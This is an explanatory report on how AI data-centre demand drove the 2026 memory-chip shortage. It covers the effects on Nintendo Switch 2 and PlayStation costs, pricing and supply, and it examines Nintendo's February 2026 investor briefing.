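# Game consoles in the 2026 memory shortage: Nintendo Switch 2 supply and a possible PlayStation delay

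## How did AI data centres cause a shortage of ordinary memory chips?

The 2026 memory shortage is a worldwide shortfall of the chips that hold data in computers, phones and game consoles. It arose because the owners of new data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) ordered more memory from late 2025 than chipmakers could produce. Memory prices were still rising in the last quarter of 2026.

In *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis*, Mochizuki (2026) reported for Bloomberg in February that Sony was considering delaying its next PlayStation to 2028 or even 2029, and that Nintendo was considering raising the price of the Switch 2. Both claims came from unnamed people familiar with the companies' thinking, and neither company responded to requests for comment.

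In a memory shortage, a console maker may have to pay more for memory, or may be unable to get enough of it. Its consoles may also reach the shops but sell less, for instance because their price went up. Evidence of one of these problems does not show that the others are happening.

### What the chips do

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the fast working memory that holds the data a processor is using. It stores each bit as a tiny electrical charge that leaks away, so the system has to refresh it constantly, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. Scientific American's *The AI boom is coming for the Switch 2* explains that a console's DRAM holds the data that the processor and graphics chip need next, such as lighting, character positions and the timing of animations. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents without power, so consoles use it to store games and saves.

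DRAM comes in several types:

- DDR5 is the current standard for PCs and servers. Servers take it on modules that the industry calls RDIMMs.
- LPDDR5X is a low-power type for phones and handhelds. The Switch 2 has 12 gigabytes of it.
- GDDR is a type for graphics chips. The PlayStation 5 and the Xbox Series consoles use it.
- HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor. Channels etched through the silicon connect the layers and carry data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

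Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, so console makers have few other suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 37.8% of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, about 87% in total, according to figures from the Taipei market researcher TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

### How AI demand takes memory away from consumer devices

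All of these DRAM types are made on silicon wafers, thin discs on which a factory forms many chips at once. A factory can process only so many wafers a month, so each wafer used for HBM leaves one fewer for the LPDDR5X in a handheld or the GDDR in a PlayStation.

A gigabyte of HBM uses the wafer capacity that would otherwise yield about three gigabytes of DDR5, a "trade ratio" of three to one, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). The ratio rises with each generation of HBM. By May 2026, Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, said that HBM took more than three times the wafer capacity per bit (Otto, *Micron*, 2026).

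TrendForce estimated that HBM took 19% of DRAM wafer output in 2025 and forecast 23% for 2026, according to Mochizuki. If each gigabyte of HBM uses three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of other DRAM, 23% of the wafers would yield only about 9% of the gigabytes.

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors, sells a rack called the NVL72, which joins 72 of its Blackwell chips and holds 13.4 terabytes of memory. That is as much memory as about 1,100 Switch 2 consoles contain, at 12 gigabytes each. If the wafers used for the rack's memory had produced ordinary DRAM instead, they would have yielded about 40 terabytes at Micron's ratio, enough for more than 3,300 consoles. This second figure is rough, because Micron states the ratio for DDR5 and the Switch 2 uses LPDDR5X.

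Chipmakers had a plain reason to accept the exchange, which is that HBM paid better. Mochizuki adds a qualification, "during normal times", and it matters for 2026. As early as October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable in 2026 than HBM3e, the HBM generation then in wide use. HBM contract prices did decline in 2026, according to DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). (DRAMeXchange is a price-tracking service that publishes TrendForce's surveys.)

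The move to HBM cannot account for the whole shortage. A rise in HBM's share of wafers from 19% to 23% cuts the share left for all other DRAM from 81% to 77%, a loss of about a twentieth. That loss looks too small to explain why prices of ordinary DRAM multiplied.

AI data centres also buy ordinary DRAM. DRAMeXchange's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) attributes this demand to a shift from training AI models to running them for users. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, responded by building general-purpose servers as well as specialised AI machines, and they ordered RDIMMs in a wide range of sizes. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, added to the demand because they give ordinary processors more work. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese-language account of figures from the market researcher Counterpoint, reports that AI data centres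 had gone from four graphics processors per ordinary processor to two.

Counterpoint's revenue data for the third quarter of 2026 fit this explanation. HBM revenue almost doubled in a year, but DDR revenue rose 500% and LPDDR revenue nearly 400%, so HBM's share of the market shrank while the shortage worsened.

The LPDDR figure matters for the Switch 2 because the console uses that type of memory, which data centres now buy too. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* lists LPDDR5X and HBM among the products whose shipments grew with AI servers. Nintendo is competing with data centres for the same type of chip, as well as for the wafers used to make it.

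Console makers are competing for memory against buyers with a great deal of money. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet together spent $217 billion in 2024 and about $360 billion in 2025, and Mochizuki gives an estimate of $650 billion for 2026. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND would absorb 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. These companies accept higher prices to secure supply, so other buyers have to match those prices or wait longer for their chips.

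Chipmakers cannot easily produce more because they need new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls in which chips are made, and these take years to build. Until then, most extra output has to come from manufacturing processes that fit more bits on each wafer. In December 2025, Micron forecast that the industry would ship around 20% more DRAM and NAND in 2026, measured in bits, but said that it could not meet its customers' demand in any market segment.

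NAND flash became scarce for related reasons. Running AI models takes storage as well as working memory, and from late 2025 cloud companies sharply increased their orders for enterprise SSDs, the flash drives used in servers. Meanwhile, NAND makers were converting parts of their production lines to the more profitable DRAM, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). DRAMeXchange's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026) reported that suppliers were also generally putting DRAM and HBM first in their capital spending.

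This badly affected small devices in the spring because their built-in storage typically uses flash packages called eMMC and UFS, which compete with enterprise SSDs for production capacity and earn much lower margins. In DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), TrendForce judged eMMC and UFS supply the tightest of any product segment. By the third quarter, the pressure on supply had eased because phone makers were ordering less.

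### Contract prices, spot prices and the delay between them

Memory chips are sold at either a contract price or a spot price. A chipmaker and a large buyer agree on the contract price for a period, usually along with a volume. The spot price is the current price on the open market, which smaller buyers pay, as do large buyers who have run short.

Spot prices can move within days. Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update* describes a week in the second quarter of 2026 when DDR5 sellers repeatedly raised their quotes and buyers with urgent orders to fill raised their bids.

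A contract delays such a price rise until the next negotiation. In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung's average DRAM price rose by about 40% and Micron's by about 17%, a gap TrendForce attributed to Micron having settled its contracts earlier. The delay ended the next quarter, when Micron's DRAM revenue rose by 81.6%.

Stocks of parts further delay the effect of higher prices, because a manufacturer first uses up the chips it bought at the old price. In July 2026, well over half a year into the surge, DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reported that more expensive components were still moving gradually through notebook makers' inventories. A large buyer's accounts can therefore look healthy for months after prices rise, but they are a poor guide to the following year.

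Supply contracts now protect some buyers from price increases for less time. A manager at a laptop maker told Bloomberg that Samsung had begun reviewing its contracts about every quarter instead of the usual once a year. Several American cloud companies, however, gained longer protection by signing multi-year agreements that limit how far suppliers can raise prices, according to DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). By the fourth quarter, such limits covered nearly half of the volume buyers were purchasing.

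A contract also doesn't guarantee delivery. In early 2026, DRAM stocks fell even at the leading PC makers, which had supply allocated to them. TrendForce noted in March that PC makers who received less than their allocation had to buy the remainder at higher prices. A company in that position first faces higher costs, and it runs short of finished products only if it cannot find the missing chips or will not pay for them.

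### Prices from late 2025 to December 2026

The table shows the change in contract prices from one calendar quarter to the next. Most figures are from TrendForce. Those for the latest two quarters come from TrendForce's table in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), and the NAND figure for early 2026 comes from Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%*. The DRAM figures exclude HBM.

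| Quarter | DRAM | Source | NAND flash | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2025 | up 45–50%, outcome | DRAMeXchange | up about 15%, outcome at one maker for a quarter ending in November | Micron |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | up 93–98%, outcome | DRAMeXchange | up about 60%, reported outcome | Tom's Hardware |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | up 58–63%, forecast | DRAMeXchange | up 70–75%, forecast | DRAMeXchange |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | up 13–18%, estimate | Evertiq | up 13–18%, estimate | Evertiq |
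| Oct–Dec 2026 | up 10–15%, forecast | Evertiq | up 15–20%, forecast | Evertiq |

Based on the two DRAM outcomes alone, contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 were 2.8 to 3 times their level in the third quarter of 2025. If the next two figures also held, DRAM prices were at least five times that level by the third quarter of 2026. NAND prices would have roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

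Actual revenue supports the forecasts for the second quarter. DRAM makers' revenue rose 59.5% from the previous quarter, while they shipped only modestly more bits. Revenue at the five largest listed NAND makers rose 77%. Counterpoint's figures, reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, also fit the longer trend, with DRAM revenue up 369% on the year in the third quarter of 2026 and shipments up only about 4%.

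The third-quarter estimates are less certain. TrendForce's *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026) relays press reports citing the chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese module maker, who said chipmakers had told customers to expect price rises of 20–30% for DRAM and 35–40% for NAND. Both ranges are entirely above TrendForce's own. Individual buyers may well have paid more than the market average.

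TrendForce's early forecasts were also much too low. In October 2025 it raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. A month later TrendForce (2025) predicted 45–50%, which proved right. For the first quarter of 2026 it first forecast 55–60%, but the actual increase was 93–98%. A console maker that based its budget on the forecasts published in autumn 2025 would have allowed for only a fraction of the actual rise.

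Price rises varied by type of memory. For LPDDR5X, the type used in the Switch 2, TrendForce forecast a rise of around 90% in the first quarter of 2026. *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026), a blog post, cites TrendForce's forecast of a further 78–83% in the second. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* then projected a rise of 8–13% for mobile DRAM as a whole. If all three forecasts were right, LPDDR5X cost nearly four times as much by the third quarter as at the end of 2025.

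Demand for GDDR was weak, with notebook makers buying less of it by the summer, but its price rose because chipmakers were moving its production capacity to other products. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), citing TrendForce's research, reported that by October chipmakers were cutting output of GDDR6, the generation used in the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series consoles, and gradually leaving that market. These cuts threaten the supply of GDDR6 as well as its price.

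Memory prices rose more slowly in the second half of 2026, but this does not mean the shortage is over. TrendForce attributes the fourth-quarter slowdown to price caps in long-term agreements and to PC and phone makers who can hardly absorb further increases, neither of which adds to the supply of chips.

Forecasts of memory supply differ. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in late October that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. At the start of December, TrendForce forecast that shipments would grow in the fourth quarter. These forecasts could both be true if supply grows for server customers and shrinks for everyone else, but TrendForce's deserves more weight because it is more recent and its source is named.

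## Why are game consoles especially exposed to memory prices?

Makers of computers, phones and consoles all faced higher memory prices in 2026, but console makers had fewer ways to respond. They cannot reduce the memory in a console already on sale, because developers write games for the full amount. They also tend to sell new consoles for little more than they cost to build, which leaves little profit to absorb an increase.

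### What a game keeps in memory

A game draws a new image, called a frame, dozens of times a second. Everything that goes into the frame has to be in DRAM when the processor needs it:

- Textures are the images that cover surfaces, such as brick, skin or grass.
- Geometry is the mesh of small triangles that gives each object its shape.
- Animation data describes how a character's joints move from one moment to the next.
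- World state is the record of what is going on in the game, such as where each character stands, which doors are open and how much health an enemy has left.

Scientific American also mentions collision calculations, which work out whether objects in the game have touched.

Textures alone can fill several gigabytes of memory. A square texture with 4,096 pixels on each side has about 17 million pixels. At four bytes per pixel, it takes up 67 megabytes, which standard compression reduces to about 17 megabytes. A scene with 300 of these compressed textures would need about 5 gigabytes to hold them.

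The game has to keep this data in DRAM because storage is too slow to supply it on demand. At 60 frames per second, a console has 16.7 milliseconds to produce each frame. According to Sony's published figures, the PlayStation 5 can read 448 gigabytes per second from DRAM and 5.5 gigabytes per second from storage. During one frame, it can therefore read about 7.5 gigabytes from DRAM but only about 92 megabytes from storage, which is roughly five of the textures described above.

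Games therefore load data before they need it, based on where the player is likely to go next. If the data arrives late, the player sees a blurred surface, an object that pops into view or a brief freeze. Faster storage lets a game load less data in advance, but the data for the current frame still has to fit in DRAM.

### Why console makers cannot cut the memory

Players expect a console to run every game released for it. Developers can make this happen because every unit of a model has the same amount of memory, and they plan each game around that amount.

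The system reserves 3 of the Switch 2's 12 gigabytes of memory, leaving 9 for games, according to Nintendo Life (2025). On the original Switch, games could use 3.2 of the 4 gigabytes. Developers have to watch their memory use closely. Nintendo gave them a tool that simulates the effects of GameChat, the Switch 2's chat feature, because chatting during a game puts extra load on the console.

If Nintendo began selling a Switch 2 with 8 gigabytes of memory, the system would still need 3, leaving 5 for games instead of the current 9. A game that uses all 9 would not run, so Nintendo would have to either persuade developers to rework their existing games or sell a Switch 2 that could not play some Switch 2 games.

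| Console | DRAM | Storage (NAND flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 2 | 12 GB LPDDR5X | 256 GB |
| PlayStation 5 | 16 GB GDDR6 | 825 GB or 1 TB |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 16 GB GDDR6 and 2 GB DDR5 | 2 TB |
| Xbox Series X | 16 GB GDDR6 | 1 TB or 2 TB |
| Xbox Series S | 10 GB GDDR6 | 512 GB or 1 TB |

The Switch 2's storage figure comes from TechPowerUp's *Final Nintendo Switch 2 Specifications Surface* (2025). The PS5 Pro and 2-terabyte Series X figures come from Evertiq's *Rising memory prices force console makers to rethink pricing* (2025). The rest are from Sony's and Microsoft's published specifications.

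A maker can safely add memory to a later model, as Sony did with the PS5 Pro, because older games leave the extra memory unused. Microsoft's Series S has less memory than the Series X, but the two launched together in 2020, so developers knew from the start that their games had to fit on the Series S. That console has 8 gigabytes available for games, according to Press Start's *The Nintendo Switch 2 Specs Have Been Revealed* (2025).

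Console makers also can't easily change the type of memory they use. A console's main processor contains circuits designed for a particular kind of DRAM, so Sony could not replace the PS5's GDDR6 with a cheaper type without redesigning the processor and the circuit board. Chipmakers are gradually moving away from GDDR6, which is therefore a problem for Sony and Microsoft even if they are willing to pay more.

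Console makers have more freedom with storage. A game runs the same on the 512-gigabyte Series S as on the 1-terabyte version, though the smaller model holds fewer games. Nick McKay, an analyst at Freedom Capital Markets, suggested that Nintendo could reduce the Switch 2's internal storage, according to *Nintendo Switch 2’s strength threatened by memory 'horror show'*, a January 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Star. McKay noted that this would move the cost to players, who would have to buy storage cards.

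### How phones and PCs differ

Phone makers release new models every year, usually at several prices. When memory becomes expensive, they can put less of it in the next cheap model or launch that model at a higher price. A phone with less memory keeps fewer apps open at once, but most apps still work. PC makers often sell the same laptop with several amounts of memory, and players can lower a PC game's settings to suit a weaker machine.

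By December 2025, phone and laptop brands were already raising prices and reducing specifications, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge to Persist in 1Q26* (2025). TelecomLead's *Smartphone buyers to face higher prices and fewer hardware upgrades in 2026* reported that Android phone makers were likely to raise the launch prices of their 2026 models and change the prices or sales periods of existing ones. Thin, expensive laptops with memory soldered to the board are an exception among PCs, according to the same article, because they have little room for a downgrade. Consoles are similarly difficult to downgrade.

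However, memory does not take up an unusually large share of a console's cost. TrendForce estimated that memory had risen from 10–15% of a smartphone's parts costs to 30–40%, according to HotHardware's *Smartphone Production Under Siege As Memory Prices Continue To Soar*. At the PC maker HP, memory and storage rose from 15–18% of parts costs to about 35%, and the company planned to raise prices, according to Engadget's *HP says RAM now accounts for more than a third*. TrendForce's forecast for the Switch 2 was 23%, well below both figures.

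Nor did flexibility spare phone and PC makers from losing sales. When TrendForce revised its 2026 shipment forecasts in late 2025, it made larger cuts to expected growth for phones and notebooks than for consoles, as Evertiq reported:

| Product | Earlier forecast for 2026 | Revised forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | up 0.1% | down 2.0% |
| Notebooks | up 1.7% | down 2.4% |
| Game consoles | down 3.5% | down 4.4% |

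TrendForce expected the largest fall for consoles, but it had forecast most of that fall before accounting for higher memory prices. Its figures are therefore not evidence that expensive memory hurts console sales more than phone or PC sales. The case that consoles are especially exposed is stronger for profits, because of how console makers price their machines.

### Low-margin consoles and profitable games

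Console makers have traditionally earned most of their profit from games and subscriptions, according to DRAMeXchange's *Memory Price Surge Squeezes Game Console Margins* (2025). They sell the console at a small profit or a loss to bring in players, then earn money from their own games, a share of the price of other companies' games, and online subscriptions.

This arrangement works best when the console gets cheaper to build over time. A maker announces a price and usually keeps the same specification for years. Meanwhile, factories become more efficient and chips normally get cheaper, so a console that began with almost no profit starts to earn some. The maker can keep the extra profit or cut the price to reach more players.

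The PlayStation 4 followed this pattern, launching at $400 in 2013 before Sony released a slimmer version at $300 three years later, according to TechRadar's *‘Every price rise this generation has been a test'*. Rhys Elliott of the market researcher Alinea Analytics told TechRadar that the most enthusiastic players used to pay the full launch price, while families, children and people returning to games bought later for less.

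Expensive memory reduces a maker's profit on each console it sells now and rules out the later price cuts that would have attracted more cautious buyers. If the maker raises its price to protect that profit, it risks a smaller installed base, losing players who might have bought games for years.

Memory is one of several costs that have stopped falling. The latest processors have become more expensive to make, and TechRadar also lists inflation, energy costs, exchange rates and American tariffs. TechInsights' *Game Console Forecast 2030* names memory as the main reason PS5 and Xbox Series prices rose years after launch, but Sony first raised the PS5's price in several countries in 2022, long before this shortage.

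Piers Harding-Rolls of the research company Ampere Analysis told TechRadar that Sony and Microsoft had also grown more reluctant to subsidise their consoles heavily during this generation. They could still use their profits on games to cover higher memory costs, an option that a phone maker with no such income does not have.

### How much of a console's cost is memory?

In early December 2025, TrendForce projected that memory would make up 21–23% of the Switch 2's hardware costs in 2026. Articles about Nintendo were repeating the figure in February 2026. It appears to come from TrendForce's paid report *Memory Price Surge Cuts Console Forecast* (2025), dated 28 November, since the report's contents include a chapter on how price rises change the cost of a console's parts.

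TrendForce forecast a 21–23% share for memory in the Switch 2 only, and projected more than 35% for Sony and Microsoft. Fintool's *Nintendo Shares Crash 11% as AI-Driven Memory Chip Crisis Threatens Switch 2* (2026), written by the company's AI agent, however, presents 21–23% as the share that memory "now" had in game consoles in general.

Evertiq published a more detailed version of TrendForce's forecast. It combines DRAM and storage, and it covers the third quarter of 2026:

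| Console | Forecast share of parts cost | Forecast rise in total parts cost since early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 2 | 23% | 15% |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 36% | 15% |
| Xbox Series X, 2 TB version | 42% | 17% |

This table lists the PlayStation and Xbox versions with the most storage, so their shares are probably too high for the cheaper models. For the standard PS5, the research company Omdia estimated a share of at least 20% in mid-2025, before the surge, according to Naavik's *The AI boom is repricing gaming hardware and rewiring the console business*.

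TrendForce made these forecasts before most of the price rise had happened. If the Switch 2's other parts stayed at the same price, TrendForce's figures imply that the console's memory and storage would cost about 2.3 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in early 2025. Contract prices in the wider market rose considerably more. If Nintendo's memory cost had risen fourfold, memory would have made up about a third of the Switch 2's parts cost.

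In November 2026, TechRadar reported that memory "now accounts for 23% to 42%" of console component costs, against about 15% historically. Those figures match the lowest and highest shares in TrendForce's table from a year earlier, so they probably repeat that forecast rather than give a new estimate. Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft do not publish what they pay for memory, so every figure for its share of their costs is an outside estimate.

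### How a price rise turns a profit into a loss

Memory can matter a lot even when it is a modest share of a console's cost. Suppose a console sells for $450 and costs $405 to build, including $81 for memory. These invented figures leave out the retailer's cut, shipping, tariffs and marketing.

| Cost of memory | Total cost | Result at a price of $450 |
|---|---|---|
| $81 | $405 | $45 profit |
| $126 (up 56%) | $450 | no profit or loss |
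| $162 (doubled) | $486 | $36 loss |
| $243 (tripled) | $567 | $117 loss |

Memory is a fifth of the console's original build cost, so doubling the price of memory raises that cost by only 20%, or $81. But the profit was only 10% of the selling price, which is less than the added $81.

The maker would have to raise the price by $36 to avoid a loss, or by $81 (18%) to earn as much per console as before. It could instead make up the money through game sales. If it earns $20 per game, each player would need to buy about two extra games to cover the loss, or about four to cover the full increase in memory costs.

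A doubling is well within the range of memory price increases in 2026. LPDDR5X prices were forecast to nearly double in the first quarter alone, which EMSNow described as the steepest rise in that memory's history.

Estimates for the real Switch 2 are similar to the example. Notebookcheck, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported that an analyst at UBS Securities (misprinted as "USB") put Nintendo's gross margin at $23 per console. The analyst expected the console's memory cost to rise from $46 to $120, causing a loss of $35–50 per console before the end of 2026. The $74 increase alone would turn the $23 margin into a $51 loss, just above the upper end of that range.

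The UBS estimate also fits TrendForce's. If the $23 margin refers to a $450 console, the console costs Nintendo $427, and memory's share of that cost would rise from 11% to 24%, close to TrendForce's forecast of 23%. The comparison is rough because gross margin can reflect costs other than parts and Nintendo's prices vary by country.

Those price differences can be large. In Japan, Nintendo launched a cheaper, Japanese-language-only Switch 2 for about $330. Hideki Yasuda of Toyo Securities estimated that Nintendo was losing about ¥25,000, or $160, per console, according to Automaton's *The Switch 2’s cheaper, Japan-only model may be generating loss of $160*. An average margin for the Switch 2 can therefore combine a profit in one country with a heavy loss in another.

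In January 2026, Nathan Naidu of Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Nintendo might have to charge 15% more for the Switch 2 to offset the cost of memory, The Star reported. That would raise the price of a $450 console to about $518. McKay thought Nintendo might regret going above $500.

### What protects console makers

These calculations assume that a console maker pays the current price for memory, but console makers often negotiate prices and volumes months ahead. TechRadar cites Elliott's estimate that this can delay the effect of a price rise by two to four quarters. A console on sale at Christmas 2026 might contain memory whose price the maker negotiated almost a year earlier.

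Market prices can differ misleadingly from a company's costs. In late 2025, TechSpot, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nintendo was paying 41% more for the Switch 2's DRAM than three months earlier and that the console's flash storage had become 8% more expensive. A January Bloomberg article attributes its data on these components to TrendForce, which tracks market prices, so the 41% may well be the rise in the market price rather than in what Nintendo pays. Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, said that long-standing agreements with suppliers had given the company some breathing room, according to Notebookcheck.

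Stockpiles and fixed-price contracts only delay the effect of higher memory prices. Naidu expected the Switch 2's margin to suffer once Nintendo had used up its stockpile and any such contracts. By June 2026, Elliott was calling the price increases then reaching consumers "lagging indicators, not the peak" (Valentine, 2026, *Don’t Expect Gaming Hardware Prices To Go Down Any Time Soon*). Companies were renegotiating at the new prices as their old contracts ended.

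Memory bought at peak prices stays in a console maker's costs for some time after prices fall, so the maker may be among the last to benefit from cheaper chips.

Large orders give console makers some bargaining power. They buy the same few chips by the million for years, so their demand is easier to plan for than that of a company that changes its products every season. But cloud companies place even larger orders, and EMSNow reported in early 2026 that consumer device makers were competing more aggressively for the remaining supply. Terms also vary by supplier. In the second quarter, Samsung was raising its mobile DRAM prices sharply in a single step while SK Hynix raised them more gradually, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26* (2026).

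A large order does not guarantee that the chips will arrive. According to DRAMeXchange, Sony cut PS5 production in 2021 from 16 million to 15 million consoles because it could not get enough semiconductors. In November 2022, Nintendo lowered its sales forecast for the original Switch from 21 million to 19 million because of a parts shortage. It later lowered the forecast to 18 million because holiday sales were weak, and finished the year at 17.97 million.

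### Why the PlayStation 5 has more room than the Switch 2

Pelham Smithers, a British equity analyst who follows the games industry, argued in January 2026 that the shortage would hurt Nintendo more than Sony. The Switch 2 was new, so Nintendo was selling it roughly at cost and might be losing money on it, Smithers told Bloomberg, as The Star reported. Sony had "more leeway" with the PS5, an older console that was earning solid margins.

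Suppose an older console has the same $450 price and $81 of memory as the invented one in the earlier example, but costs only $330 to build because its other parts have become cheaper. Its maker earns $120 per console. If memory doubles in price, that profit falls to $39, while the maker of the newer console loses $36 per console.

Memory's share of a console's cost determines how quickly that cost rises when memory becomes more expensive, and the profit margin determines how much of the rise the maker can absorb before it loses money. TrendForce forecast a much higher memory share for the PS5 Pro than for the Switch 2. Sony began with more profit per console, according to Smithers, but its larger memory share would use up that profit faster, so a long enough shortage could eliminate the PS5's advantage.

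The consoles' ages also affect their exposure. Sony had spent five years building an installed base when the shortage began, so it can sell games and subscriptions to those players even if few people buy a new PS5. Nintendo was still trying to attract players to the Switch 2, released in June 2025. Elliott told Valentine that higher hardware prices become a problem for a platform when they keep out new players who spend money. Elliott thought new players were still joining at a healthy rate in June 2026 and that the PlayStation audience was still growing.

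Sony raised the price of the PS5 in 2026 even though the margins that Smithers described gave it room to absorb higher costs. Elliott told TechRadar that this was because Sony now treats its hardware as "a gateway it would rather not subsidise".

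## Did Nintendo warn in February 2026 that it might run short of Switch 2 consoles?

Nintendo gave no such warning. At a results briefing on 3 February 2026, Furukawa told investors that high memory prices could reduce the company's profit if they persisted. He also said Nintendo did not expect a lack of supply to disrupt production. Some news coverage nevertheless described a supply problem.

People planning to buy a console might have to pay more if memory is expensive, but they might not find one in shops if there isn't enough memory to make them.

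### How news coverage described the problem

The games site Attack of the Fanboy made the most direct claim about supply, writing in an undated article that the shortage had left companies like Nintendo "struggling to get the memory they need". In the same article, it predicted price rises, citing a leaker called CentroLeaks.

Other outlets were less direct. APH Networks' *Memory Shortage Could Raise Switch 2 Price, Delay PlayStation 6*, reposted from PC Mag, described consumer electronics brands in general as "struggling to secure enough supply". Weatherbed reported in The Verge that Sony and Nintendo were feeling "squeezed by RAM shortages" and referred to "dwindling chip supplies". Both articles drew on Bloomberg's report of 16 February, but the passage on Nintendo that PC Gamer quotes from that report is about a possible price rise.

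Scientific American covered the briefing under a subheading about "tightening supply for Nintendo and other hardware makers". The news aggregator Briefly carried the article as *The AI data center boom could cause a Nintendo Switch 2 memory shortage*. In the article, however, Furukawa warns only about profit.

Such wording can describe the memory market accurately and still mislead readers about consoles. Although memory was scarce worldwide, a company with supply contracts can keep getting the chips it needs while paying more for them.

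A small change of wording can also make a warning about costs sound like a warning about a shortage. Rallies' *Nintendo shares drop 10% after revenue miss and chip shortage concerns*, a summary for investors, reported that high costs could erode Nintendo's margins "if supply remains constrained", whereas Furukawa's condition was that prices stayed high.

Some outlets, such as VGC in *Nintendo president says increasing memory costs won't affect Switch 2 price*, described the discussion as one about profit and pricing. ChannelNews' *Nintendo Shrugs Off Chip Cost Surge As Switch 2 Lifts Profits* overstated Nintendo's supply position. It reported that the company had secured enough components to withstand near-term price spikes, but Furukawa had claimed only "a certain amount" of components and products.

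### What Furukawa told investors on 3 February

Nintendo published an edited summary of the questions and answers in the original Japanese and in English. The English version is *Nine Months Financial Results Briefing for Fiscal Year Ending March 2026 (Online)* (2026). Nintendo's fiscal year ends on 31 March, so "the next fiscal year" in these answers means April 2026 to March 2027.

The first question was about how memory prices were affecting the Switch 2's profitability and whether the console's price might change. Furukawa replied that Nintendo was holding long-term discussions with suppliers to secure a stable memory supply. As a result, he said, the price surge had not significantly affected hardware profit between October and December 2025, and he expected no significant effect between January and March 2026. He added that if high prices lasted through the next fiscal year and beyond,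 they might put pressure on profitability.

Nintendo had not decided to change the console's price. Furukawa said any such decision would also depend on the installed base, sales trends and the state of the market.

In answer 4, he said Nintendo's policy was to avoid selling hardware at a loss "as much as possible", but that it looked at profitability worldwide. The company could therefore lose money on consoles sold in Japan and still keep to the policy if it earned enough elsewhere.

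The questioner had asked whether Nintendo would prioritize hardware profit or a larger installed base. Furukawa did not choose, but he called the console's second and third years very important, because a larger installed base would let Nintendo sell many more games. Notebookcheck reported that he had suggested Nintendo would absorb a "temporary deficit". That phrase is not in Nintendo's published summary, although answer 4 does not rule out a deficit.

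In Answer 5, Furukawa said he did not expect higher memory prices to affect Nintendo's accounts immediately in the next fiscal year, because the company had inventory on hand and more consoles in production. He is more cautious in the Japanese text, Nintendo's *2026年3月期 第3四半期決算説明会（オンライン） 質疑応答（要旨）* (2026), where he says he does not expect a *large* impact immediately, which allows for a small one.

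In question 6, an investor asked whether Nintendo's unusually high inventory was a deliberate stockpile against rising memory prices, and whether it could secure more before its contract prices changed. Furukawa said the inventory was high because Nintendo had started production early to have enough consoles at launch, then expanded its capacity in case holiday demand exceeded projections. He did not say whether the company could buy ahead at the old prices.

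He said Nintendo expected some effect on profit if memory prices kept rising over the long term, but "we do not anticipate constraints in our production plans due to insufficient supply" for "the next fiscal year and beyond".

The Japanese version of this answer also differs slightly from the English. It opens with "at present" and "as regards memory", which qualify the whole sentence, including the part about supply. Furukawa was therefore saying what Nintendo expected about memory as of early February, not guaranteeing that no part would ever run short.

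Nintendo's sales figures showed no sign of a worldwide console shortage either. It had shipped 17.37 million Switch 2 consoles to shops by the end of December (sell-in), and players had bought 15 million by the fourth week of that month (sell-through). The gap of 2.37 million overstates the stock in shops, because sell-in included consoles shipped for the new year sales season. Furukawa described stock levels as appropriate overall, though they varied by region.

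Nintendo kept its forecast of 19 million consoles for the fiscal year, which left only 1.63 million for January to March, compared with roughly seven million sold in the previous quarter. Furukawa said Nintendo had always expected a drop because it shipped more consoles than normal before the holidays to prevent shops from selling out.

Furukawa's tone had changed since the autumn, but about costs rather than supply. On 5 November 2025, in Nintendo's *Six Months Financial Results Briefing/ Corporate Management Policy Briefing* (2025), he said he expected to maintain the Switch 2's profitability for the time being, partly because mass production would lower some costs. Three months later he said memory prices were rising faster than Nintendo had expected.

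### The January interview and the shortage in Japan

Japan's shortage of Switch 2 consoles began when the console launched in June 2025, months before memory prices surged. Many Japanese shops and websites initially held lotteries for the right to buy the console, according to Wang's article *Memory price surge spares Nintendo's Switch 2 so far* in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES.

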